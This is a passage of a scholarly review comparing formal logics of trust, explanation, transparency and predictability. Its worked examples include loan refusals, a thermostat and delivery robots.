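Herzig also separates formulas about the physical world from formulas about beliefs, and allows only the physical kind in goals. The applicant's goal of learning why the bank refused her is about her own beliefs, so this logic can't express her trust in the bank to explain its decision. Herzig plans to remove the restriction in later work.

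Herzig and Lorini's earlier paper comes closer to describing the trustee's reasons. Besides trust in what someone will do here and now, Herzig and colleagues define dispositional trust, the belief that someone would act under certain conditions. For example, a customer may trust that a shop will send her order once it believes she has paid. The conditions can describe a motive, such as the shop's wish to do what customers want or its obedience to a rule. If the customer wants the order and believes the conditions are now met, her dispositional trust becomes trust here and now.

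A tenant with dispositional trust might believe that the thermostat turns on the heating whenever the room falls below 19°C. She can now offer her visitor an explanation, but it may be false. Suppose the device is really a timer that starts the heating at six, and the flat only gets cold after six. Her rule is true and predicts well, but the cold does not cause the device to act. The definition of dispositional trust requires a condition under which the trustee acts, and a condition can be a reliable sign of an action without being the reason for it. Logicians have developed separate logics of "knowing why" to capture this difference.

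### Distrust counts as ignorance

Herzig also defines two ways of not trusting. He describes mistrust as a form of ignorance, where the truster has no information about the trustee, usually because they have never dealt with each other. It prompts her to look for information. Distrust is the belief that the trustee is untrustworthy and will act badly, usually after a bad experience, and it prompts her to stay away. The formulas are:

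- Mistrust: Goal ∧ ¬B₁(Causes ∧ Can ∧ Will)
- Distrust: Goal ∧ B₁(Causes ∧ Can ∧ ¬Will)

These formulas don't match the descriptions, because anyone who satisfies the formula for distrust also satisfies the one for mistrust. Suppose the tenant remembers setting the thermostat to holiday mode. She believes that it could turn on the heating but won't, which is distrust. Since her beliefs are consistent, she doesn't also believe that it will, so she doesn't believe the whole of "Causes ∧ Can ∧ Will" and also satisfies the formula for mistrust. She is therefore classed as ignorant, although she knows what the thermostat will do.

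The formula for mistrust covers everyone who has the goal and doesn't trust the trustee, for whatever reason. One could limit it to people who are undecided by adding that the truster doesn't believe "Causes ∧ Can ∧ Will" to be false either. Mistrust and distrust would then exclude each other, but disbelief in an agent's competence would need a third name. A tenant who thinks the thermostat is broken wouldn't mistrust it, because she isn't undecided, and wouldn't distrust it, because distrust requires her to believe that it can do the job.

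The distinction is worth repairing because it affects what an explanation could achieve. If an applicant knows nothing about how a bank decides, an explanation gives her some of the information she wants. But if she is convinced that the bank will treat her unfairly, she may not believe the explanation.

### Trusting what someone says

Believing an explanation also involves trust, though of another kind. The logician Churn-Jung Liau devised a logic called BIT, for belief, inform and trust, in which an agent trusts another's judgement about whether something is true. Dastani, Herzig and colleagues (2005), in *Inferring Trust*, set out its central axiom:

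(BᵢIᵢⱼφ ∧ Tᵢⱼφ) → Bᵢφ

If agent i believes that agent j has told her φ, and trusts j about φ, then she believes φ. This axiom includes neither a goal nor an action. We can also use it to infer a lack of trust. If an investor knows that a website has quoted her an exchange rate but doesn't believe the figure, then she doesn't trust the website about it.

Suppose φ is "the bank refused you because of your income". By the axiom, the applicant believes this if she already trusts the bank about it. The explanation therefore relies on existing trust, and can create trust only if she can check it. The Vienna court raised the same problem of checking in CK's case. BIT can't be used to analyse the content of the explanation, because the whole sentence is a single proposition and "because" has no meaning of its own.

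Dastani and colleagues observe that Liau's logic describes the consequences of trust but not its sources. They add questions, which an investor can use to test a website before trusting it, and topics, which let her extend her trust in the website from exchange rates to interest rates.

Pearce and Uridia (2015), in *Trust, Belief and Honesty*, found another gap in BIT, which lets someone trust a speaker about φ, and believe that the speaker has told her φ, without believing that the speaker believes it. They propose axioms that link trust to honesty. In the stronger version, the truster believes that the speaker believes φ, while in the weaker one she believes only that the speaker doesn't believe φ is false. A shopper at a flea market may accept that the seller honestly thinks an appliance works, then find signs of damage and leave without it.

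*A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity* (Leturc and Bonnet, 2018) presents a logic for trust in a speaker's sincerity. A police officer can trust the sincerity of two witnesses who contradict each other, since one may be honestly mistaken, but cannot trust the sincerity of a witness who contradicts herself. Liau's logic, by contrast, lets someone trust a speaker about both φ and its negation, which makes sense for a person who asks a question and is ready to accept either answer.

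A refused loan applicant needs an explanation that is true as well as sincere. She may have every reason to trust the honesty of a loan officer who reads on a screen that her income was too low and tells her so, but the explanation is false if the system actually relied on something else.

More recent logics track the sources of beliefs more closely. In the *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025), each belief carries two labels, one for the information it is based on and one for the information taken on trust. A belief must be true if it involves no information taken on trust. The labels can be used to explain the truster's belief by tracing it to the sources she relied on, but they don't explain what those sources did. *Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge* (2026) starts from the principles that trust has to be earned and that trust begets trust. Trusting a claim is weaker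 than verifying it, so a trusted claim may be false.

### Trust as a probability

In Herzig's example, the tenant either trusts the thermostat or doesn't. In *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) instead quantify trust, using a logic called PRTL* based on Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory. They wanted to help people judge how much to rely on autonomous machines, and mention a driver who died in a Tesla after trusting its autopilot too much.

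The main example is a game in which Alice has $10 and Bob has $5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he can turn the $15 into $40, then either share it equally or keep it all. In experiments most people invest, although standard theory predicts that a selfish Bob would keep the money and that Alice, foreseeing this, won't invest.

PRTL* defines two measures of trust. Alice's competence trust in Bob is his best chance of success among all the intentions he could adopt, averaged over the situations she considers possible and weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Her disposition trust is calculated the same way, but uses his worst chance among the intentions he might really adopt. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 70% chance that Bob is generous and will certainly share the money, and a 30% chance that he will certainly keep it. Her competence trust is 100%, because he is able to share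 in either case, and her disposition trust is 70%. If she requires trust of at least 70% to invest, she invests.

Disposition trust is strict because it depends on the worst intention an agent might adopt. Suppose instead that Alice knows Bob chooses at random and shares the money 99 times out of 100. Her disposition trust is still zero, because he might adopt the intention to keep it.

Explanation has a small part in this logic. Huang and Kwiatkowska write that their approach can help to explain decisions based on trust, but these are the truster's decisions, such as Alice's decision to invest because her trust in Bob reached 70%. The model also contains Bob's goals, such as selfishness, so someone who studied it might also be able to explain his choice, but the trust formulas need only the probabilities. In an extended version under the same title, Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019)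 assume that the modeller supplies the goals along with the rest of the system. For a learned lending system, the modeller would have to supply goals and intentions that nobody can determine from its parameters.

### Thresholds for acting alone

Of the logics of trust, Costantini and Pitoni's covers explanation most fully. *A Trust Extension of L-DINF for Explainable Multi-Agent Decision Making*, presented in June 2026, adds trust to L-DINF, an existing logic of agents that work in groups. An evaluator gives each agent one of five trust levels, from very low to very high. A policy authority, which may be separate from the evaluator, sets two thresholds for each critical action. An agent at or above the autonomy threshold may act alone, one at or below the blocking threshold may not act, and one between the two has to delegate.

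In one example, a junior analyst works out that a cyberattacker has compromised a computer. The analyst wants to disconnect it from the network and has the skill and authority to do so, but has only a medium level of trust. The policy blocks agents with low trust and requires very high trust to act alone, so the analyst must delegate. The team borrows a senior colleague with very high trust, who chooses to restrict the computer's network access instead because it causes less disruption. If the authority raised the blocking threshold to medium, the logic would block the analyst, even though the analyst's abilities had not changed.

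In this scheme, an agent delegates to someone else because others don't trust it enough, whereas in Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, people delegate to an agent because they trust it. A bank, for example, could give its lending system a medium trust level and require medium trust for approving a small loan but very high trust for refusing one. The system could then approve small loans by itself but would have to pass possible refusals to an officer, much as the health insurer's software does with claims.

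Costantini and Pitoni call the results explainable because each one follows from a trust level and a published threshold. The analyst can learn exactly why someone else had to act. This explains who was allowed to decide, and it helps with accountability because it is clear who set each value, but it doesn't explain the decision itself. The evaluator chooses the trust levels outside the logic, by any method, and so could give an opaque system the highest level and let it act alone.

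The logic's definition of intention is even less helpful for explaining what an agent does, because an intention of the kind it defines can't be the reason anyone acted. Under this definition, an agent intends an action if the agent can perform it and the evaluator trusts the agent enough. Taken literally, this means that the junior analyst intends everything the analyst is able and sufficiently trusted to do, and loses an intention when somebody else lowers the rating.

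### How much of this a computer can check

Herzig kept his logic small so that computers could work with it. Without beliefs, checking whether a formula can be true, or whether it is true in a given situation, is PSPACE-complete, which roughly means it takes a reasonable amount of memory but possibly a very long time. The standard logic of agency is harder (NEXPTIME-complete). But every trust formula contains beliefs, and Herzig only conjectures that adding them makes the problem no harder. PRTL* is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can check every formula in every model, even if the formulas concern only one agent's beliefs. Huang and Kwiatkowska identify three restricted versions that a program can handle. The first covers only events within a fixed number of steps and takes at most exponential time. The second allows any number of steps but only one agent's beliefs and trust,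 without nesting, and is PSPACE-complete. The third is the only one known to be fast, with a running time that grows polynomially, but it is limited to trust with a probability of 100%. Castelfranchi and Falcone wouldn't count this as trust, since they hold that trust always leaves some chance of failure. For L-DINF, Costantini and Pitoni prove completeness, meaning that the axioms suffice to prove everything that follows, only for formulas that don't involve trust.

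## How does explaining a decision differ from predicting it or seeing inside the system?

Herzig's logic of trust can't express why a thermostat turns on the heating. Logicians who study classifiers, which are systems that sort cases into categories such as "approve" and "refuse", can express simple reasons. They can therefore define prediction and explanation in the same terms and find out where the two differ.

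### Rules an observer can't exclude

A classifier assigns a verdict to every possible combination of features. Liu and Lorini (2022), in *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems*, consider classifiers with only yes-or-no features, such as whether an applicant has a guarantor. If an observer knows exactly which rule the classifier follows, the classifier is a white box to her. If she doesn't, she can usually still exclude some rules, perhaps because she has seen earlier verdicts. Liu and Lorini represent a black box as the set of rules she can't exclude. She knows that a claim about the classifier is true if it holds under every rule in that set.

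Their overview, *Logics for Binary-input Classifiers and Their Explanations* (2022), applies this to prediction. The observer knows the verdict on an applicant if every rule in the set gives that verdict.

To explain the verdict, she needs a sufficient reason. This is a set of the applicant's own features that fixes the verdict: as long as they stay the same, changing the applicant's other features makes no difference. The set must also contain nothing superfluous, so that leaving out any feature would break the guarantee. Writing K for "true under every rule she can't exclude", prediction and explanation look like this:

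- She can predict the refusal if K(the rule refuses the applicant).
- She can explain it if there is a set of features R such that K(R is a sufficient reason for the refusal).

The same set R has to work under every rule. It isn't enough that each rule has some sufficient reason of its own.

A counterfactual explanation lists features that, if changed, would have reversed the decision. Liu and Lorini also define a stricter version, the contrastive explanation, in which changing all the listed features reverses the decision but changing only some of them doesn't. The two are the same when only one feature is listed.

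Liu and Lorini's *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (2021) uses an example to show how a sufficient reason differs from a contrastive explanation. A lender accepts only people who have a job and are either male or own property. It rejects Alice, who has a job and rents a flat in the city centre. The sufficient reason is that she is female and owns no property. It leaves out her address and her job because changing them would not have changed the decision. One contrastive explanation is that she is female, and another is that she owns no property, since the lender would have accepted her if either fact had been different. Liu and Lorini call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender, could have reversed it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when some contrastive explanation consists entirely of protected features, as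 one of Alice's does.

### One refusal under three rules

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who has a steady income, large debts and no guarantor. It might be following any of three rules:

- Rule F approves anyone with a guarantor, and anyone with a steady income and no large debts.
- Rule G approves only people with a guarantor.
- Rule H approves anyone with a guarantor, and anyone without large debts.

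| Applicant | Rule F | Rule G | Rule H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, large debts, no guarantor (the applicant) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Steady income, no large debts, no guarantor | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| No steady income, large debts, no guarantor | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| No steady income, no large debts, no guarantor | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| Anyone with a guarantor | Approve | Approve | Approve |

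A loan officer has worked out that the bank uses either rule F or rule G. The bank would refuse the applicant under either rule, so the officer can predict the refusal but can't give a sufficient reason for it. Under G, her lack of a guarantor is enough by itself. Under F, the bank approves applicants without a guarantor if they have a steady income and no large debts, so the reason is her debts together with her lack of a guarantor. That pair isn't a sufficient reason under G, because the debts are superfluous. The officer also can't tell her whether paying off her debts would help.

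The officer can still truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with a guarantor, because that is true under both rules. The CJEU suggested that roughly this kind of explanation might be enough for CK, the customer who was refused a phone contract. In the loan case, the explanation doesn't show whether the bank counted the applicant's debts against her at all.

An auditor has worked out that the bank uses either F or H. Under both, the applicant's large debts and lack of a guarantor are the sufficient reason for the refusal, so the auditor can explain it and can tell her that she would have got the loan without the large debts or with a guarantor. But the auditor can't predict what the bank will do with someone who has no steady income, no large debts and no guarantor, because F would refuse that person and H would approve them.

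Three yes-or-no features make eight kinds of applicant. F and G disagree about only one of the eight, and so do F and H, so the officer and the auditor are equally good at forecasting the system's decisions. But the officer is unsure what the system would decide if the applicant paid off her debts, while the auditor is unsure what it would decide for someone who differs from her in two of the three features.

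Liu and Lorini model learning as the removal of every rule that conflicts with new information. If the officer resubmits the form with the debts cleared, an approval rules out G, and the officer can then explain the original refusal. The auditor would learn nothing from the same test, because F and H both approve the new form. So the analyst who changed one entry on a form could find an explanation without learning how the system treats other people.

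In Liu and Lorini's example, the observer has submitted a paper to a conference. She knows that the system accepts papers that are significant, original, clear and anonymous, rejects any that aren't anonymous, and never accepts a paper while rejecting another that is at least as good on every feature. Her paper lacks only clarity, and it is accepted. One rule that fits what she knows accepts it for being original and anonymous, and another accepts it for being significant and anonymous, so she knows no sufficient reason for its acceptance. She couldn't have predicted the acceptance either, because a rule that accepts only papers with all four features also fits what she knew, and it would have rejected hers. In the choice between F and G, the observer fails only to explain the decision.

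A sufficient reason also explains fairly little. A steady income can help an applicant under F and never matters under H, yet the sufficient reason for this refusal is the same under both. Baum and colleagues wanted Herbert, their human resources manager, to learn what role each consideration played, and a sufficient reason wouldn't tell him. Liu and Lorini's classifiers also consist only of inputs and an output, so two systems that always give the same verdicts have the same sufficient reasons, even if they work differently. If a lending system estimated people's ethnicity from their address and then relied on the estimate, its sufficient reasons would include the address but not the estimate.

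### Holding the whole rule

In Liu and Lorini's logic, anyone who has the rule can explain all its verdicts. This is because every verdict of a classifier with finitely many features has at least one sufficient reason, and the logic assumes that people know everything that follows from what they know. That assumption is realistic for a table with eight rows, but with 50 yes-or-no features the table would have more than a quadrillion. An engineer who had the complete rule could enter any form and get the verdict at once. The system would be transparent to her and she could predict it perfectly, but she might still be unable to find the reason for a single refusal.

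*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) tests the common belief that linear models and decision trees are easier to interpret than neural networks by comparing how much computation it takes to answer the same questions about each.

| Question about one applicant | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features fix the verdict by themselves? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
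| What is the smallest change that would reverse the verdict? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that fixes the verdict? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many possible applicants with these features would the model approve? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means that the time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model. For an NP-complete problem, no known method is fast in every case, though a proposed answer is easy to check. For a coNP-complete problem, one can easily check a counterexample, such as another applicant who shares the listed features but gets a different verdict. #P is the corresponding class for counting problems. Researchers believe that a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would remain hard even with a machine that solved NP problems instantly.

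The results support the common belief about neural networks, but they don't settle whether trees or linear models are easier to interpret, since each does better on one of the questions. Using a finer measure, Barceló and colleagues found evidence that deep networks are harder to interpret than shallow ones. They don't claim that computation time is the right measure of interpretability, which also depends on what people can understand.

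For both decision trees and neural networks, finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is easier than finding the smallest sufficient reason for it. The kind of explanation the CJEU suggested is therefore easier for a company to produce.

Decision trees can cause difficulty even though people can read them. An officer can always follow an applicant's path down the tree and list the answers along the way. Together those answers fix the verdict, but some may be unnecessary. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) mentions a simple, fast algorithm for finding a reason with no unnecessary entries. One can start with the applicant's whole form, try leaving out each entry in turn, and leave it out for good if the remaining entries still fix the verdict.

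The procedure may not find the shortest sufficient reason, and guaranteeing the shortest takes much longer. Suppose a rule refuses anyone who is bankrupt and anyone who both is self-employed and rents. If all three are true of an applicant, there are two sufficient reasons for the refusal, and the procedure might find the longer one.

The same procedure works for neural networks in principle, but each step requires a hard check. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) proposes to speed this up by merging neurons that behave alike, which produces a smaller network. The smaller network's output range contains the original's output, so features that determine the smaller network's decision also determine the original's.

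Accepting a reason that is only nearly the shortest doesn't make the search much easier. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that for two variants of the sufficient reason, it is NP-hard to guarantee one within a factor of almost n of the shortest, where n is the number of features. Listing all n features would already come within a factor of n.

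Another option is to require less certainty. A bank might accept a reason if at least 70% of people who share the listed features get the same verdict. Such reasons can be shorter, but adding a fact to one can stop it from being a reason. Under rule F, with every combination of features equally common, the bank refuses 75% of people without a guarantor, so the lack of a guarantor counts as a reason at the 70% level. Adding the applicant's steady income lowers the figure to 50%, so the two facts together don't count as a reason. Removing facts one at a time therefore isn't a reliable way to find the shortest reason. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* proves that finding these looser reasons is hard even for decision trees, and even when the reason doesn't have to be the shortest, only one from which nothing more can be removed. Even estimating the size of the smallest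 one is hard for trees, according to *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023), on an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

The difficulty largely disappears for questions about the system as a whole. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) ask which features are enough to fix the verdict with a given probability, averaged over all applicants. Adding a feature never lowers this average. Under rule F, knowing only whether applicants have a guarantor gives an average of 81%, and also knowing their income raises it to 88%, even though income lowered the figure for the refused applicant. Fast methods can therefore find a set of features in which each one is needed to reach the required probability, even for neural networks, provided that a fixed sample of data is used in place of the whole population. Finding the same kind of explanation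 for one person remains NP-hard.

A bank could therefore tell its regulator, with fairly little computation, which features drive its lending, but have much more trouble telling an applicant which of them decided her case. These are worst-case results, and a lending model with a dozen inputs may never pose this difficulty. But they show that someone with access to the whole system cannot always extract the reason.

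### Access to data, code and reasons

A bank that promises transparency could disclose several different things. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022) distinguishes transparency about the algorithm, about the code that implements it, and about how the code runs on particular hardware and data. For learned systems, "the algorithm" could mean the training procedure or the trained model, and people can follow only the training procedure. As *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out, there is nothing mysterious about how engineers train a neural network, and students in a first course often write parts of the procedure themselves.

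Access to data would let the refused applicant see her own file and perhaps the records of earlier borrowers. She might discover that the bank had counted a debt twice, but not how debts affect its decisions. Access to code, including the trained parameters, would show the officer that the bank uses F and not G. Because F is short, the officer would also have the reason for the refusal. If the bank's rule had a million parameters, the officer would have the rule but not the reason. The auditor has the reason, which may be as short as "large debts and no guarantor", without having seen the code.

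Under the broader definition in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022), a system is transparent to a person to the extent that she is in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. By this definition, the lending system is to some extent transparent to the auditor, but opaque to an engineer who has a complete copy and can't find the reasons for its decisions. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people use "transparency" both for properties of an AI system and for what its users are in a position to know.

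Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, define opacity entirely by what a person is in a position to know. An algorithm is opaque to someone at a given time if she lacks justification for its input, its procedure or its output. In their example, a neural network that recognises faces is opaque to a user if she does not know which images the engineers trained it on, if she does not know what a convolution (one of the network's operations) is, or if the network reports that two photographs show different people when she knows that they show the same person.

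Their formal version uses a logic of evidence, in which a person may hold several bodies of evidence that conflict with one another. An algorithm is transparent to her if she meets three conditions of different strength:

- She knows the input, which means that it is the same in every situation she considers possible.
- She has evidence for the procedure, which means that at least one of her bodies of evidence supports it. Another may count against it.
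- She believes the output, which means that it holds once she has combined her evidence as far as she can without contradiction.

Kubyshkina and Petrolo construct a model for each way of failing, with the other two conditions satisfied, which shows that the conditions are independent.

The analysis helps a person discover which kind of justification she lacks, but it doesn't measure whether she can explain a decision. A user who learns what a convolution is understands the procedure better but still can't say why the network matched two particular faces. The auditor who has no evidence favouring F over H lacks justification for the procedure, so the lending system is opaque to the auditor, who can still explain the refusal. The condition on outputs is odder still, because an applicant who rightly doubts a verdict has a source of opacity that a customer who believes whatever the bank's computer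 tells him does not.

### Knowing why

The refused applicant can prove that the bank refused her by showing its letter, but this proof doesn't explain why the bank refused her. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations in Automated Decision-Making*, make a similar point about a bank that says its algorithm produced a "no". That may be a reason for the refusal, but they compare it to telling a child "because I said so".

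Justification logic can keep such grounds apart because it records both a belief and what it rests on. Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023), in *Providing personalized Explanations*, use it to define when a person understands an explanation. The formula ⟦t⟧A means that a person justifies A by t, where t might stand for a document, an observation or an argument. If d justifies "if A then B" and t justifies A, then the combination d·t justifies B. Unlike perfect reasoners, people in this logic don't combine their justifications automatically, so an explanation can teach them something by making the connection.

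Suppose the officer gives the applicant an explanation in three statements:

- A: half of her income goes on debt payments.
- B: she is likely to miss repayments on a new loan.
- C: the bank refused her.

She can justify A with her bank statements (t). If she can also justify the step from A to B (d₁) and the step from B to C (d₂), the explanation gives her d₂·(d₁·t) as a justification of C. But she has never missed a payment, so she may not see why A leads to B. Her justification is then d₂·x, where the variable x marks the gap. Luo and colleagues say that a person understands an explanation if her justification of its conclusion contains no such variables.

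The officer can now fill the gap with a further statement, D, that one large unexpected bill would leave her without enough money. If she can justify the steps from A to D (d₃) and from D to B (d₄), then d₄·(d₃·t) replaces x, and she understands the refusal. The letter would also justify C, but not through the steps in the explanation, so having the letter doesn't count as understanding the refusal. Luo and colleagues compare their account to the logic of knowing why, in which someone who knows why something is true has a justification for it.

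Luo and colleagues also describe how the conversation should go. The officer may offer only explanations they can fully justify, and should prefer the one with the fewest points the applicant might not accept, then the one with the fewest steps. The applicant replies by marking which statements she can follow. Luo and colleagues prove that the conversation ends with her justifying the conclusion, as long as the officer is aware of some explanation she would understand.

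Besold and Uckelman also hold that a good explanation depends on who is asking. "Because it reflects light of a certain wavelength" explains why a car is red in a physics lesson but not at a car dealer's. They require an explanation to be relevant to the question and to help the hearer act in a more informed way, but it need only be approximately true. Luo and colleagues are stricter, since in their logic only something true can have a justification without gaps. This difference matters to the refused applicant. If the bank uses F but mentions only the missing guarantor, its explanation is approximately true, but she may spend months looking for a guarantor when she could have paid off her debts.

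However, an explanation can have true premises and sound steps without identifying what the system responded to. The tenant's thermostat, for example, is really a timer that starts the heating at six, and her flat only gets cold after six, so the heating is on whenever the flat is cold. If she has good evidence for this, she can justify every step of the explanation "the flat is cold, and the heating is on whenever it's cold", and she counts as understanding it. Similarly, the officer who is unsure between F and G can justify saying that the bank refuses everyone with large debts and no guarantor, although under G the debts are irrelevant. Justification terms only record what the listener's belief depends on, so finding out what the heating or the bank depends on requires asking what would have happened if the circumstances had been different.

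### Learning why after the decision

People can often explain a decision that they couldn't have predicted. Suppose an applicant thinks that the bank either uses rule H or approves everyone, so she can't predict its decision. If the bank refuses her, she can conclude that it uses H and explain the refusal by her debts and her lack of a guarantor.

*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) uses a logic that can represent this timing, with operators for time, for what a person knows and for what would have happened if something had been different. It treats explainability as an intended flow of information about how an outcome would have changed under different conditions (counterfactual dependence). Security researchers use related logics to control where information in a system can go, often to keep it secret, but here the aim is for it to reach the person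 who needs it.

In one example, a recruiter fills a post in every round and has a preferred field (accounting, sales or IT) and a preferred gender. The applicant applies with a field and a gender, and gets an offer if both match. Neither side sees the other's choice beforehand. In one version of the system, the applicant learns the recruiter's preferences after the decision, and in the other she never does.

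Finkbeiner and Siber's main requirement for such a system is that at every moment:

no offer → for some profile P, K(if she had applied with P, she would have got the offer)

Here K means that something is true in every course of events that would have looked the same to the applicant so far. Suppose a woman applies for IT when the recruiter wanted a woman for sales. If she learns the recruiter's preferences afterwards, she knows that applying for sales would have got her the job. If she never learns them, she can't rule out that the recruiter wanted an accountant, in which case applying for sales would also have failed. Only the first case meets the requirement, yet the two cases are equally predictable, and in neither does she have a strategy that guarantees she will eventually get an offer.

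The second version does meet a weaker requirement, that she knows some profile would have succeeded. She knows she should have done something differently, but not what. Similarly, the officer who is unsure whether the rule is F or G knows that a sufficient reason exists but not what it is, because each rule has one but no single reason is sufficient under both.

But an applicant who knew what the officer knows would have an explanation by the main requirement, because she would know that a guarantor would have got her the loan. Liu and Lorini's definition of a sufficient reason is more demanding. The appropriate standard depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants the loan can start looking for a guarantor, while someone who suspects that the bank misjudged her debts needs to know whether they affected the decision.

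Counterfactuals also show that the timer controls the heating. If the flat had been warm at six, the heating would have come on anyway, so nobody can know that it came on because of the cold.

One can't tell from a single run whether a system meets such a requirement, because what a person knows depends on all the other runs that would have looked the same to her. Computer scientists call properties that relate several runs hyperproperties. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that a computer can check their requirements on any system with finitely many states, though not necessarily quickly. The check covers only the intelligibility half of explicability, since none of the operators represents a person who answers for the outcome.

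The writer of the requirement must also decide which alternatives count. "If she had applied with P" refers to the courses of events most similar to what happened, and the designer specifies what "similar" means for each person. Finkbeiner and Siber suggest leaving out changes of gender for the applicant, because an explanation she can't act on may be of little use to her. If a woman applies for sales but the recruiter wanted a man, she then has no explanation under the main requirement, although the recruiter may have one. Alice's case raises the same problem. Liu and Lorini note that buying property is the more practical option for her, but that she could also allege bias. She can do that only if someone tells her that the lender would have accepted a man.

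## What do "explicable" and "predictable" mean for robots that plan?

Researchers in automated planning, the part of AI that works out sequences of actions to reach a goal, also describe behaviour as "explicable" and "predictable". But they call behaviour explicable when it fits what an observer expects of the agent, whether or not anyone explains it or answers for it.

This planning sense of "explicable" differs from the ethical sense, and behaviour can be explicable in one sense without the other. Suppose a loan officer has long assumed that the bank's system rejects everyone from a poor district. When it rejects another applicant from there, its behaviour is explicable to the officer in the planning sense, even if nobody can say why the system rejects these people. If a different rejection astonishes the officer but comes with true reasons and a manager who takes responsibility for it,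 that decision is explicable only in the ethical sense.

People also don't always want what they expect. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a robot that vacuums while elderly residents are asleep. A resident may not want the robot to do this, or may not expect a robot to be designed to do it. A resident who has grown used to the noise would expect the vacuuming, and so find it explicable, but still not want it.

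### Three properties of a route

Dragan and colleagues first separated legible from predictable motion in robotics in 2013, according to *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026). Other groups then used these words, along with "explicable" and "transparent", in overlapping and sometimes conflicting ways. Chakraborti and his co-authors proposed a common set of definitions:

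- Explicability is how close a plan is to what the observer expects, given a goal she knows.
- Legibility is how far the agent's actions narrow down the goals it might have.
- Predictability is how far its actions so far narrow down the rest of the plan, given a goal she knows.

The formal conditions compare two models. The agent plans with its own model of the world, its abilities and its goal, and the observer has a model of the agent that may be wrong. Every plan must reach the agent's goal in the agent's own model, because otherwise it wouldn't work. The three conditions concern the observer's model. Let C(s, g) be the set of plans that start with the actions she has seen, s, and reach the goal g in her model. In simplified form, the conditions are:

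- Explicable: C(s, g) contains at least one plan.
- Predictable: C(s, g) contains at least one plan and otherwise as few as possible.
- Legible: there are as few goals as possible for which C(s, g) contains a plan.

The contents of C(s, g) depend on how good a planner she takes the agent to be. Only optimal plans count if she expects it to find the best plan, but any plan that works counts if she expects only basic competence.

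Suppose a robot leaves an office's reception desk with a parcel for the kitchen. The observer knows that it is going either to the kitchen or to the copy room, and expects it to take a shortest route. The robot never turns back, and it can set off in three ways:

- The main corridor lies on the shortest routes to both rooms. From its far end, there are two equally short ways to each room.
- The service corridor is longer. It ends at a junction with a single passage to each room.
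- The garden door leads to a long path around the building. From there the robot can't reach the copy room, but it can enter the kitchen by either of two doors.

| First move | Explicable? | Legible? | Predictable, if she knows the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | Yes | No, it could be going to either room | No, there are two ways to finish |
| Service corridor | No, it is too long | No, it could be going to either room | Yes, there is one way to finish |
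| Garden door | No, it is too long | Yes, only the kitchen is left | No, there are two ways to finish |

Each first move has exactly one of the three properties. For explicability, the table counts only the shortest routes, but for the other two it counts every route still open.

In practice all three are matters of degree and can change as the robot moves. An odd first step may make sense after the third step. In the service corridor example, the observer could foresee the rest of the route only after an unexpected start, so predictability here is narrower than being able to forecast a lending system's decision on any form.

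Planning researchers sometimes call legible plans "transparent", although someone watching a robot cross a room has no access to its code. The robot's behaviour can be explicable to an observer even if she is wrong about its goal. For example, she may wrongly think it is delivering coffee, but its behaviour is still explicable to her if a coffee delivery would look the same.

Which property matters most depends on the situation. A 2015 experiment by Dragan and colleagues found that legible movement worked better than predictable movement for people working with a robot. Chakraborti and his co-authors suspect that explicability matters less over time, because people get used to a machine's quirks. Legibility and predictability stay useful, since even someone who knows a robot well may need to know where it is going now.

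### When the observer suspects a fault

An observer who sees the robot leave by the garden door may think that it is broken, rather than that it is going to the kitchen. The definition of legibility does not account for this, because it assumes that she has already listed every goal the robot could have.

In *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) add the missing possibility to the observer's several hypotheses about the robot. This is a catch-all hypothesis that the robot's behaviour fits none of the models she knows, and under it every possible behaviour is equally likely. She usually thinks the catch-all improbable at first. She then updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of what she saw under that hypothesis, and dividing by the total.

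Suppose the service corridor is closed. The observer is 90% confident in the expected model, that the robot is making an ordinary delivery, and gives the catch-all 10%. She thinks that on an ordinary delivery the robot would take the main corridor with probability 0.8, take the garden path with probability 0.05, and wait at the desk with probability 0.15. Under the catch-all, which leaves out waiting for simplicity, each route has a probability of 0.5.

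| What she sees | Expected model | Catch-all | New belief in the expected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.72 / 0.77 ≈ 0.94 |
| Garden path | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.045 / 0.095 ≈ 0.47 |

The explicability score is proportional to the probability of everything except the catch-all, so the main corridor scores 0.94 and the garden path 0.47. If she saw the robot take the garden path again on a second delivery, her belief in the expected model would drop to about 0.08.

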